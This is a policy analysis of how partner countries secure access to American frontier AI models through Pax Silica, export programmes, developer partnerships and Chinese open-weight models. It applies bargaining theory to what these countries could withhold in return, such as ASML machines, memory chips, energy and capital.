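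The *Pax Silica Declaration* encourages joint work on everything from mineral refining to frontier models, but only one sentence deals directly with access. The signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. This commits them only to trying, and they don't define "trusted partners", so a country can't be sure that signing makes it a trusted partner. The declaration has no clause on suspension, voting, disputes or withdrawal.

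The framework is a little clearer about what members are supposed to do. They intend to strengthen investment screening, take "complementary actions" against unfair trade practices, and cooperate in enforcing their policies to protect sensitive technology. These intentions are not binding either. NDTV's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Competition With China*, which carries a Reuters report, describes the whole framework as non-binding and says it aims to push partners towards joint projects and export controls.

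Members get some practical benefits. Reuters reports that they can take part in shared investment projects, and the Atlantic Council article mentions a "concierge" service to help them buy American AI. Some countries offer a lot to join. The Philippines has proposed a 4,000-acre industrial centre for electronics manufacturing north of Manila that critics warn could displace farming and fishing communities, according to Philstar's *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026). In November the country's Board of Investments still expected to sign before the end of the year.

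Thirty-five governments signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement in June. It commits them to favouring growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Reuters calls the statement symbolic, but Washington will probably cite it if a signatory later wants to regulate American models.

On 15 November 2026, ten of the Pax Silica countries signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. It mentions "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" only in its preamble, and its main clauses are about which technologies and infrastructure the members should protect (reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). The declaration uses the term "super intelligence" throughout because Trump has ordered the US government to use it for AI, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to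 safeguard AI supply chains*. A footnote in the declaration says that for some participants the term means artificial intelligence.

The ten countries also resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five. One would cover cooperation across the AI supply chain, and another would cover "safe harbors", which the declaration does not define. These groups could give partners somewhere to raise a complaint about access, but the text does not oblige the United States to discuss a cut-off there or to delay one.

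On Monday, the day after the signing, the Commerce Department released its new chip rule. Singapore, which had signed both declarations, and the UAE were on the list of countries that now need licences. The rule also requires factories to get a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so those without approved status already would face immediate disruption. Joining the United States in calling security a shared endeavour therefore did not exempt these three of the nine partner countries from new American restrictions, though the department may have had good reasons for worrying about diverted chips.

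The conditions of membership may also be changing. The declaration does not stop members from joining rival initiatives. If the State Department sends the letter it drafted in the summer and acts on it, the department will have added an exclusivity rule without asking the other signatories to agree.

### Export packages and their buyers

The American AI Exports Program is more concrete, since it involves products. Under the program, which comes from Trump's Executive Order 14320, consortia of companies assemble packages, and the Commerce Department decides whether to promote them abroad. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the terms.

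Each package must cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications in areas such as healthcare or public administration. An American company must lead the consortium. The department presumes that the hardware qualifies if at least 51% of its value is American. American owners must normally hold at least 51% of the company behind the model. The consortium may not include companies from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China.

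Foreign companies can take part, but their role is limited. In exceptional cases, one may provide most of the hardware or the AI models as what the department calls a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in packages for its own country. A South Korean developer could therefore supply the model in a package for South Korea but not in one for Japan. The programme will thus give little help to partner countries that hoped to use it to build up each other's AI industries.

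The benefits in the call go to the sellers. A chosen consortium may receive introductions to foreign governments, faster handling of export licences and referrals for federal financing, but selection does not guarantee financing or approval of a licence. The call gives foreign customers no right to continued service. According to a separate notice in the Federal Register, the executive order requires every package to comply with US export controls. The department could therefore use those controls to stop a package it had promoted.

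The call allows a package to include an open-weight model from a foreign developer if an American company installs, secures and supports it. A French model could qualify, but not a Chinese one. A buyer with its own copy of the weights and its own chips could keep running the model after the American company left, but the call doesn't require any consortium to offer this. The department keeps properly marked commercial details confidential, so outsiders will probably not learn who controls the weights in a particular sale unless the buyer tells them.

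The Commerce Department received 78 applications and chose 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that Salesforce is also on the list. The department announced its choices on 16 November, the day it released the chip rule, and opened a second route from 30 November for groups formed around a single deal. These groups need to supply only the layers that the deal requires, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. This may suit partners better, since a country with its own models could buy chips without also taking an American model.

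It is too early to say how much the programme adds. Before the selection, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. The department is doing some filtering, since it has turned down or not yet chosen more than half of the applications, but the 33 successful groups might still have found the same customers without help.

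The programme's call gives a stronger rating to markets where American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. A government known to be considering Huawei may therefore get more attention than one that would buy American anyway.

### Access through a developer

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic deals with individual organisations, so a bank or a power company can be a member while its government has no access. Anthropic began in April 2026 with roughly 50 organisations. It then proposed expanding to 120, but the White House blocked the plan, citing national security and a shortage of computing power, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank in Dubai. In May, ORF Middle East could find no publicly announced member from outside the United States.

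Foreign regulators had no procedure for challenging this. Germany's Bundesbank publicly called for European access. Singapore was already a member of Pax Silica when Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and should not assume it would always get new models early.

Anthropic later planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and Axios reported in July that the expansion was continuing after the June export controls ended. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. A foreign member therefore depends on decisions by both Anthropic and the US government, and has no known right of appeal against either. SK Telecom lost its place after a private instruction from the White House.

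A member that loses access to Mythos keeps the benefit of the software weaknesses it has already used the model to find and repair. But new software brings new weaknesses, and attackers may by then have better models. Axios reported that the EU filled part of the gap with OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it waited for Mythos, but a single American order could have restricted access to both models.

Through OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025, OpenAI offered to help governments build data centres at home, to provide versions of ChatGPT suited to local languages and public services, and to set up funds for start-ups. Partner countries would share the cost and invest in the wider Stargate project, including in the United States. OpenAI said from the beginning that it would coordinate the programme with the US government. Stargate UAE was the programme's first project.

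Most of the contracts for these projects are unpublished, so it is hard to say what each government has secured. Britain published its July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, a statement of intent with no legal force. Other governments may have negotiated firmer terms in private, such as reserved capacity in a local data centre. Even those terms would not protect a government from an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, as long as OpenAI controls the weights.

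### China's offer

China's most attractive offer requires no agreement between governments. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V4 models under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute them. ORF Middle East reports that V4 costs about a seventh as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged V4 about eight months behind the American frontier.

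This arrangement offers the best protection against suspension of any in the table, but a country needs the hardware to run the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Even at only four bits per parameter, the weights would need about 1.4 terabytes, more than twice the memory of a standard server with eight H100 chips. A ministry could afford that, but serving millions of people would require many such servers, and the chips would probably be American.

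ORF Middle East warns that, even with open weights, a government cannot easily check a model for bias or hidden backdoors, because the developers have not published the training data or the full training method.

Partners have no more say over the next Chinese model than over the next American one. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was weighing restrictions on overseas access to some leading Chinese models. Beijing has already interfered with Chinese AI abroad, ordering Meta in April to undo its two-billion-dollar purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved from Beijing to Singapore. That order concerned a company sale, not a country's access to a model, but it suggests that Beijing can still exert control over a business that has moved to another country.

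Chinese companies such as Huawei and Alibaba also sell cloud services and data-centre equipment abroad. Supply is limited because Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia and has a huge market at home. Buyers also have to consider the American reaction, since the Bureau of Industry and Security warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could breach US export controls.

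China's diplomatic offer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. This makes it more formal than Pax Silica, and its members may well have clearer rights to vote or withdraw. Beijing says its purpose is to promote cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. The public accounts mention no duty to supply models or chips, so voting rights would not give members any control over what DeepSeek releases.

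A country that joins the Chinese organisation could lose its place in the American camp. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both that organisation and Pax Silica, and its dual membership alarmed Washington. Its government hoped that Pax Silica would bring investment, technology transfer and AI infrastructure, and the country has critical minerals that the United States wants. It could lose those benefits by staying in the Chinese organisation, which, as far as is publicly known, has not promised it any chips. If it left, it could still download Chinese models.

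## How does dependence change a country's bargaining position?

Dependence weakens a country's bargaining position mainly because a stalemate hurts the country more than the supplier. Economists have studied this kind of bargaining since the 1950s, and even their simplest model explains why a country can benefit from a backup system it never has to use.

### Splitting the gains

Suppose a partner country and a provider state disagree about the terms on which the partner may use frontier models. An agreement would be worth S per year to the two of them together. Until they agree, the partner has only its interim fallback, p, which is the value of whatever it can still use during the dispute, such as an older model or staff who can do the work by hand. The provider state's fallback, d, is the value it gets without the partner during that time.

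The standard prediction comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, define it as the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If the sides can pass value to each other one for one, for example by paying money, each gets its fallback plus half of what the agreement adds. The partner's share is then:

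(S + p − d) / 2

Suppose the two sides would have 100 in total with an agreement (S), while without one the partner would have 40 (p) and the provider state 20 (d). The agreement then adds 40 to their combined 60. If they split that gain equally, the partner ends up with 60 and the provider state with 40.

Now suppose the partner spends several years moving its public services onto the provider's models. Its old systems fall out of use, its specialists leave, and p falls to 10. The partner's share drops to 45, even though the provider state has made no threat. A reserve that brought p back up to 40 would restore the share to 60, so it is worth buying if it costs less than 15 a year. The partner benefits even if it is never cut off, because negotiators on both sides know how well it would cope without access.

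The partner can also improve its share by reducing d, the provider state's payoff in a stalemate. Lowering that payoff by 10 points helps the partner as much as raising its own stalemate payoff by 10 points, so it matters whether partners have anything to withhold, such as lithography machines.

However, the reserve makes the two sides poorer overall. If it costs 10 a year, the partner is 5 better off and the provider state is 15 worse off. This combined loss becomes important when many countries buy reserves at once.

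Haggling can produce a nearly equal split. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two people take turns making offers, and both lose time whenever one refuses. If they are equally patient and can reply quickly, they settle at once and share the gains almost equally.

### Why a plan to leave is different

A country's outside option is the best lasting alternative it would have if it left for good. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argue that a permanent alternative makes no difference unless it is better than what the party would get by staying. This is known as the outside option principle. They complain that economists often naively used the outside option as p in the formula.

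The partner whose share has fallen to 45 would gain nothing from an alternative worth 40, because the provider state knows that the partner would lose by leaving. An alternative worth 50 would raise the partner's share to 50, because the provider state would have to match it. The provider state would agree because it would keep the other 50, which is more than its fallback of 20.

A government could spend years improving its alternative from 20 to 40 and gain nothing in negotiations. Spending on the interim fallback raises the partner's share immediately, by half a point for each extra point of p.

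Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested the principle in an experiment and found that it predicted deals well compared with the older method. However, experimental bargaining differs greatly from diplomacy, and the result depends on the rules. In the standard version, a player can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer. Binmore and colleagues report that if a player can instead make a final offer and leave as soon as the other side refuses it, several outcomes become possible, and in some of them the threat to leave is effective.

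Capacity that a country can use during a dispute therefore differs from a plan to leave. The 1989 survey gives the example of a strike, where the relevant fallbacks are what each side receives while the strike lasts. A strike fund helps workers even if none of them has another job available. Similarly, a few months of capacity on an older model would help a ministry through a dispute, even if the ministry could never rely on that model permanently. A three-year plan to move everything to Chinese open-weight models might be an excellent outside option, but it would have been useless as a fallback in June 2026, when Fable 5 returned after 18 days. A model already running on the country's own chips could serve both purposes.

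A lasting alternative can still matter below the threshold if the talks might collapse. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) distinguish two reasons to settle, impatience and the risk of breakdown. The greater the risk of breakdown, the more the split depends on what each side would have afterwards.

Suppose the partner has a fallback of 10 and a lasting alternative of 40, and the yearly risk of collapse equals the rate at which both sides discount the future. The relevant value of p is then 25, halfway between the two. If the provider state's fallback is 20 in both cases, the partner's share rises from 45 to 52.5. A government that expects the provider to negotiate erratically therefore has more reason to invest in a plan to leave.

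### Hold-up

Many investments are useful only with one supplier. Once a country has rewritten its software and retrained its staff to use an American model, it can't get back the money it spent by leaving, and the supplier can demand new terms, a problem economists call hold-up.

Hold-up can discourage integration that would benefit both sides. In the invented example, suppose closer integration would raise the joint value from 100 to 120 a year but reduce p from 40 to 10. The partner's share would fall from 60 to 55, while the provider state's would rise from 40 to 65. A partner government that foresaw this would refuse, even though integration would create an extra 20 a year. If the provider state could guarantee the partner 65, both would gain, because the provider state would receive 55 instead of 40. The provider state therefore also benefits when the partner can believe its promises.

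The November 2026 chip rule has some features of hold-up, even though it targeted Chinese customers. Foreign data-centre operators that had already bought their chips were in a weaker position to object to the new duties than they had been before building anything.

Some governments respond by putting off the commitment. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) examines South Korea, Singapore and India, and argues that states in their position delay and hedge because an early choice could lock them into the wrong technology or the wrong alliance. Waiting protects a country's fallback, but the country goes without the benefits of integration in the meantime.

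### Control of the hubs

The formula doesn't explain why the United States is so often the provider state. Farrell and Newman (2019) offer an explanation they call "weaponized interdependence". They argue that global networks tend to become centralised because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections. Firms build these hubs to save money, which gives the governments with authority over the hubs a means of coercion that nobody designed. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) explicitly defines the condition as a source of bargaining advantage.

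Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use a hub. It can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, a state needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can exercise that authority. The United States and its allies had both for SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. Farrell and Newman judged that the United States could monitor internet traffic but had no domestic institutions that would let it demand that other states be cut off.

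API access to frontier models resembles SWIFT more than the internet because requests go to a few American companies. The Commerce Department blocked foreign users in June, though on disputed legal authority. The panopticon effect, in which a state gathers information from networks under its jurisdiction, could also matter. A developer can see how heavily a foreign ministry uses its model and for what. If the developer's government obtained those records, it would have a good idea, before negotiations began, of what the ministry could do without the model.

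Farrell and Newman cite an older view, held by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that such imbalances would fade as new connections gradually filled the gaps in global networks and made the United States less central. In AI, the evidence is mixed. The rising American share of computing power fits Farrell and Newman's account, but open-weight models let a country avoid the hub once it has downloaded them. Farrell and Newman exclude from their account commodities that have many suppliers and need no network. Downloaded weights fit that description better than API access does, but the chips needed to run them do not.

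### When every country defends itself

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model what happens when other governments expect a dominant power, or hegemon, to exploit its position. They use financial services as their main example. The model has three stages:

1. Each government taxes, subsidises or restricts its firms' use of the hegemon's service and of a home-grown alternative.
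2. The hegemon tells foreign firms to make payments or other concessions if they want to keep the service, and the firms accept or refuse.
3. Firms produce with whatever services they still have.

The hegemon makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, so it can demand everything a firm gains from the service, leaving the firm no better off than if it had refused. In the invented example, a partner with a fallback of 10 would be left with 10, instead of the 45 it gets under Nash's equal split. Raising its fallback to 40 would then be worth 30 a year, twice as much as under the equal split. A country that can't make counter-offers therefore has the most to gain from a reserve.

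The hegemon also wants foreigners to use more of its service and less of their own, because its threats work better when the alternatives are poor. Other governments anticipate this, and in the simplest version of the model each one blocks the hegemon's service completely and subsidises its own. They end up worse off than they would be without a hegemon, and the hegemon gains nothing, because no foreigners use the service it could withhold. The paper acknowledges that complete separation is an extreme result, and its fuller model produces only a tendency in that direction.

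If the hegemon can commit to taking a small enough share of the gains, other countries start using its service again and both sides benefit. Clayton and colleagues suggest that international organisations can provide such a commitment, and that a powerful state may therefore benefit from rules that bind only itself.

AI only partly fits the simple model. Training a frontier model is expensive and serving an extra customer is relatively cheap, so large developers have an advantage, as large payment systems do. But a tax office doesn't need to use the same AI model as other tax offices, whereas a bank needs a payment system that other banks use. Countries can therefore leave an AI supplier one at a time with less disruption than leaving a payment system would cause. However, few have a domestic frontier model to subsidise, so the complete separation in the simple model isn't realistic for most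 of them.

The paper's most useful result for partner countries is that a hegemon's power rises sharply as it approaches full control of a supply. Clayton and colleagues say that controlling 95% of an input is very different from controlling 85%, because the additional 10% can give a medium-sized economy a workable alternative. This supports what Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in response to the June cutoff: "It is never a good idea to have one option" (quoted in Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). A modest second source may be enough, and at a much lower cost than self-sufficiency. But spare capacity that would suit one country won't meet demand if twenty countries lose access on the same evening and all turn to it.

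The United States could also weaken its own leverage. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that this leverage will last only while American models are far enough ahead to be worth having and allies find the terms credible. Broad or unpredictable restrictions could push allies to build their own systems or move closer to China.

### Joining because staying out got worse

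Powerful states can weaken a country's alternatives without threatening it. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues in *Ruling the World* (2000) that some states join an arrangement even though they would have preferred that it never existed. The founders can go ahead without them, and once they do, staying out no longer preserves the status quo. In one of his cases, the United States and Canada agreed on free trade between themselves. Mexico then risked losing trade and investment by staying out, and it sought the deal that became NAFTA.

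Suppose a country gets benefits worth 50 a year on its own. Its neighbours then form a club that diverts suppliers and investors, and the country now gets 30 outside the club or 40 inside it. It joins willingly but is 10 worse off than before the club formed. Similarly, Pax Silica's membership may be growing because governments are enthusiastic, or because their competitors have signed and they don't want to be last in line for chips.

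Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* argues that international institutions adapt faster when dissatisfied members have good alternatives, because those members can credibly threaten to leave. In the early 1980s, Japan sought more votes and staff positions at both the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and threatened to withhold money from them. It got what it wanted much more quickly at the World Bank. In Lipscy's account, this was because many governments and private bodies can give development aid, whereas there are strong reasons for a single worldwide institution to handle financial crises.

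The comparison is persuasive because the two institutions date from the same conference in 1944 and have nearly the same members. Lipscy's article *Explaining Institutional Change* also uses these similarities to test the theory. Still, this is only one pair of institutions, and other differences between them could have contributed.

Gruber and Lipscy both think a state's influence in an arrangement depends on how well it could do outside it, and Gruber adds that the founders can sometimes make being outside worse. Frontier AI currently looks more like crisis lending than development aid, because it has so few suppliers. If Lipscy is right, partners should expect any American-led arrangement to reform slowly unless Chinese models, or their own, become good enough to be an alternative.

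Leaving an arrangement can give a country less bargaining power than being able to leave. The United States withdrew from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in the 1980s after failing to get more say for the largest contributors. An American official had predicted that the threat of withdrawal would speed up reform. According to Lipscy, serious reform came only in 1999, and the United States stayed away for nearly twenty years. If the largest contributor to the budget had to wait that long, a small country that left an AI arrangement could easily get no response.

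### Where the formula goes wrong

The equal split depends on both sides being equally patient. In Rubinstein's model, a partner that discounts the future at twice the provider's rate gets a third of what an agreement adds instead of half. With a fallback of 10 in the invented example, it would get about 33 instead of 45. Raising the fallback to 40 would then be worth 20 a year instead of 15, so impatient countries have more reason to build a reserve. The split can be even more unequal in a version Binmore and colleagues describe, where each side pays a fixed cost for every round of delay. The side with the lower cost gets all or nearly all of the gains, however small the difference.

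A ministry that can't pay benefits because of a cutoff will usually be in more of a hurry than Washington. But a cutoff that also hits American customers, as the one in June did, gives Washington a reason to hurry too, so the partner isn't always the more impatient side.

In the basic model, each side also knows what the other stands to gain or lose, so they settle at once and no cutoff happens. In practice, a provider state may think that a partner's fallback is worth 10 when it is worth 40, and insist on terms that the partner will refuse. The partner could correct this mistake by publicly running a service on its backup for a week. It would be wise to test the backup privately first, because a failed public demonstration would reveal the partner's weakness.

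Public commitments can also cause a deadlock. Binmore and colleagues discuss a model by Vincent Crawford in which negotiators commit themselves to demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down, and sometimes both refuse to move. President Macron's warning that France would not buy models that somebody could switch off may strengthen his bargaining position, but it also makes an ordinary commercial compromise harder to defend.

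The provider state, too, is made up of several bargainers with different fallbacks. Cameron Kerry, a fellow at Brookings, writes in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) that the June order clashed with the administration's own priority of exporting American AI. Officials who promote exports lose when a partner leaves, while security officials may see this as a success. The developer loses revenue but doesn't control the decision on access. A partner that hurts American companies therefore can't assume that the department controlling access will feel the pressure.

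Firms and governments within a partner country can also have different interests. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger examine when a hegemon should pressure firms and when it should pressure governments. A firm considers only its own costs, which may be much smaller than what the hegemon gains from its concession. For example, a telecoms company might drop a Chinese supplier to keep an American model without considering the damage to its country's fallback option. A government would be more likely to consider that damage, but if it gave in, it could also make other firms comply.

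Adding more countries makes the outcome much harder to predict. In an example from Binmore and colleagues, three bargainers must all agree, and if they are patient enough, any division of the gains can be an equilibrium. A coalition of partner countries might therefore do much better than its members would separately, or it might spend its time arguing over how to share the benefits, and the two-party formula doesn't predict which.

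Finally, the formula assumes that the sides can trade their demands. This fits disputes over price or investment well but may not fit disputes over security, because an official who thinks a model is too dangerous for foreigners to use won't necessarily change his mind in return for a larger data-centre investment. In the invented example, the partner has a fallback of 10 and the provider state has one of 20, so together they have 30 without an agreement. If the provider state believes that the risks of supplying the model reduce the joint value of an agreement to 25, there is no deal that both would accept. The partner's fallback then gives it no leverage, and it has to rely on that fallback until the provider state changes its mind about the risk.

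## What can partner countries withhold in return?

American AI firms need many things from partner countries, including chipmaking machines, memory chips, electricity, money and customers. A government that lost access to frontier models could in principle withhold some of these. In the bargaining formula, this would lower what the United States gets from a stalemate.

The value of such a lever depends on how soon withholding would hurt the provider state, how much it would hurt the partner, and whether the provider state could withhold something in reply. Speed is a problem for most partners, because a developer can switch off API access in an evening.

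### ASML and chipmaking equipment

The Netherlands seems to have the most leverage of any partner country. ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, needs a Dutch licence to export them. Each machine takes months to assemble and costs from $200 million to more than $400 million, according to HotNews.ro's *Mutarea pregătită de SUA privind cea mai valoroasă companie din Europa*. ASML warned in October 2026 that its planned output would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, so customers could not easily replace lost deliveries.

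If the Dutch government tried to use these machines to regain access to a frontier model, stopping sales to American factories would have little effect on the supply of AI chips. The United States provided only about 16% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, and ASML's largest customer is TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. To do serious damage, the Dutch would have to cut off Taiwan, which has no part in the dispute.

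The damage would also come slowly, because installed machines would keep running. They do need maintenance, and IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that yields (the share of chips that work) at Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's servicing. That estimate is for older machines, but if it is roughly right for Taiwan too, the June suspension would have been over for about eleven months before a Dutch embargo affected any factory. Investors would react much faster, though, and Washington might notice their alarm first.

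If Europe blocked ASML's exports, the company would lose most of its business, since less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of more than €32 billion came from Europe (Casteels 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). The machines also contain American technology. ASML's San Diego division, which grew out of the American firm Cymer, develops and builds the light source for every machine. The United States could block exports of the light sources or use its foreign direct product rule to claim authority over the finished machines. Shutting ASML down completely would also hurt American chip companies, so the United States would more likely retaliate in another way, such as with tariffs.

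In past disputes over ASML, American influence has been much easier to see than Dutch influence. The Dutch government licensed an EUV sale to China in 2018, and American officials then lobbied it to revoke the licence, according to IEP@BU's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*. The Dutch government did so in 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House. In January 2023 the two governments reportedly agreed on further controls. ASML said then that the agreement would take time to become law (Fortune, 2023), but the restrictions followed that year, when China accounted for about a third of ASML's revenue.

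The Substack writer guywj concludes from this record, in *The Future's Not Set*, that ASML gave Europe almost no leverage and mostly attracted American pressure, because the United States can escalate in so many other fields. That may be too pessimistic, since the disputes were about sales to China and the Dutch never tried to withhold machines from the factories that supply American firms. The record shows that Washington can overcome Dutch reluctance, but it is weaker evidence of what a Dutch refusal to supply would achieve.

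The Netherlands would lose less by withholding cooperation against China. Washington wants ASML to stop selling and servicing older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which Chinese firms have learned to use to make near-frontier chips. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that China's several hundred DUV machines will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end chips in 2026. If the Dutch declined to tighten export controls, ASML would keep its Chinese sales. Casteels cites Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, who argue that America's need for Dutch consent gives Europe leverage.

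Congress may soon remove that need. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they failed, the United States could extend its rules to any machine with a single American component. The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's Chinese sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). In *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. On 2 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and HotNews.ro reported that Congress could pass it that month as part of the annual defence bill. Even with so much at stake, Dutch officials have lobbied and complained but apparently have not threatened to withhold anything.

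### Chip fabrication and memory

Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips, and South Korea makes much of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to them. Withholding either would hurt sooner than withholding lithography machines, because an American chip designer would notice a missing shipment within weeks. Chips already in data centres would keep working, but expansion would slow. Memory is especially scarce. CSIS reports that memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, that data centres were expected to take 70% of the year's supply, and that production in the United States is very limited.

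Countries that withheld supplies would lose heavily, since their manufacturers would be turning away their best customers during a boom. Taiwan also depends on American weapons for its defence, and South Korea on American troops. Neither government is likely to risk that protection over access to a model.

A country may also lose this kind of leverage by using it. After Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own producers (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). American controls seem to be having the same effect in China, where the firm Aishengna has launched its own DUV machine. The machine is not yet competitive with ASML's, but an observer quoted in a report on Euronext said the controls had "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography".

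### Electricity, sites and the UAE's bargain

Countries such as Norway, Canada and the Gulf states can offer cheap power and room for data centres. A host can refuse a site before construction, which deprives the developer of capacity it would have had in a year or two, though the developer can look elsewhere. Once a data centre is running, the host can cut its electricity, which stops the computers at once.

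In *Cut Off*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes that hosts build on this by offering American companies favourable terms for data centres, including cheap or guaranteed energy, in return for contracts that guarantee access to frontier models. A company that broke its contract would lose power to an expensive data centre. But if it stopped supplying access because the US government ordered it to, the host would be punishing a company that had no choice. Cutting the power would also scare off other investors, and the United States could refuse export licences for the host's next chips.

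The UAE tested how much leverage its energy and capital gave it when it negotiated its chip deal in 2025. Leicht is less impressed than Chatham House by what it won. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, he said the Emiratis "couldn't ask for much", because letting them have the chips at all was already contentious in Washington.

Both views are defensible. Few countries could have won permission to import so many chips, but the UAE seems to have used all its leverage to get it, with none left to secure a guarantee of further supply.

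The UAE loses leverage as it fulfils its side of the deal. The data centres it finances in the United States are under American jurisdiction, so it can't take them back in a dispute. It could stop further payments, which would hurt the builders when they next needed money. It could also cut the power to its own campus, but that would shut down computers that Emirati organisations may rely on. Meanwhile, the United States controls the chips for every later phase. A host with similar assets would do better to release its money in stages, each conditional on continued access.

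The companies can leave too. Leicht says that OpenAI partly went back on its Norwegian project, which is now mainly a Microsoft one.

### Capital and customers

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, suggests that middle powers invest in American developers once their shares are publicly traded, and ask for access guarantees in return. It imagines investments of billions or even trillions of dollars. Anthropic announced plans to go public in June 2026, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). But someone who buys shares on a stock exchange usually pays another investor, and the company owes the buyer nothing beyond what it owes other shareholders. A government has more bargaining power when a developer is raising new money. Even then, withholding investment works only if other investors don't provide the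 money instead, and the developer can't promise that the US Commerce Department won't restrict access. The United States can also block foreign investments or freeze assets.

Market access looks stronger, especially for the EU, which has hundreds of millions of consumers. Lost sales would hurt a developer immediately, but how much depends on whether it has spare computing power. Leicht points out that serving another customer costs a software company almost nothing, while every reply from a frontier model uses scarce chips. A developer that has run out of capacity can sell the same computing time to someone else, so being a willing buyer gives a country little leverage. A large market would matter more if chips became plentiful.

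Forethought argues that middle powers should use more AI because this makes cutting them off more expensive for the developers. Heavier use also means that a cut-off hurts users more, so it strengthens a country's position only if the country keeps its fallback working.

A government that bans American models to punish Washington also cuts off its own users. It could close other markets instead. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument allows it to respond to economic pressure with tariffs or with limits on services, investment and public contracts. In IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU*, Tobias Gehrke of the European Council on Foreign Relations traces the idea to 2018, when Trump threatened sanctions on European companies that traded with Iran. The United States can retaliate with similar measures, and it already brings unrelated issues into technology talks. Leicht says American negotiators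 raised food safety standards during talks on a US–UK technology deal in December 2025.

### Talent and military support

Britain, Canada and other partners train many AI researchers, but a democratic government can't easily stop them from taking American jobs. It can pay them to stay, but this would take several years to affect American developers. Chatham House considers Google's purchase of the London company DeepMind in 2014 a major strategic loss for Britain. This leverage may also be weakening. Leicht says that AI coding agents already do much of the work at frontier developers, and that the best agents are American. A foreign laboratory that hired researchers back might therefore be unable to get the tools they were used to.

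Allies can also refuse the United States military bases, intelligence or diplomatic backing. In a crisis, this could hurt the United States within days, though at quieter times it might have little effect. The United States could retaliate severely, because many of these allies depend on its protection. CSIS warns of European concern that Washington could punish non-compliance with its export controls by withholding weapons and intelligence, and Leicht gives Ukraine as an example of where Europeans are exposed. For allies that depend on American protection, refusing cooperation could easily be more dangerous than going without the model.

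### The threat to turn to China

Forethought recommends that middle powers be ready to side with China if the United States won't give them enough AI access for their national security. It has in mind mainly Britain, the rest of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The argument depends on several premises:

- A country without frontier AI cannot protect its national security.
- Middle powers cannot catch up by themselves, so China is the only other supplier.
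- The United States might lose the race with China, and it needs its allies' chips, equipment and diplomatic support to win.
- China would provide access that the United States had refused.
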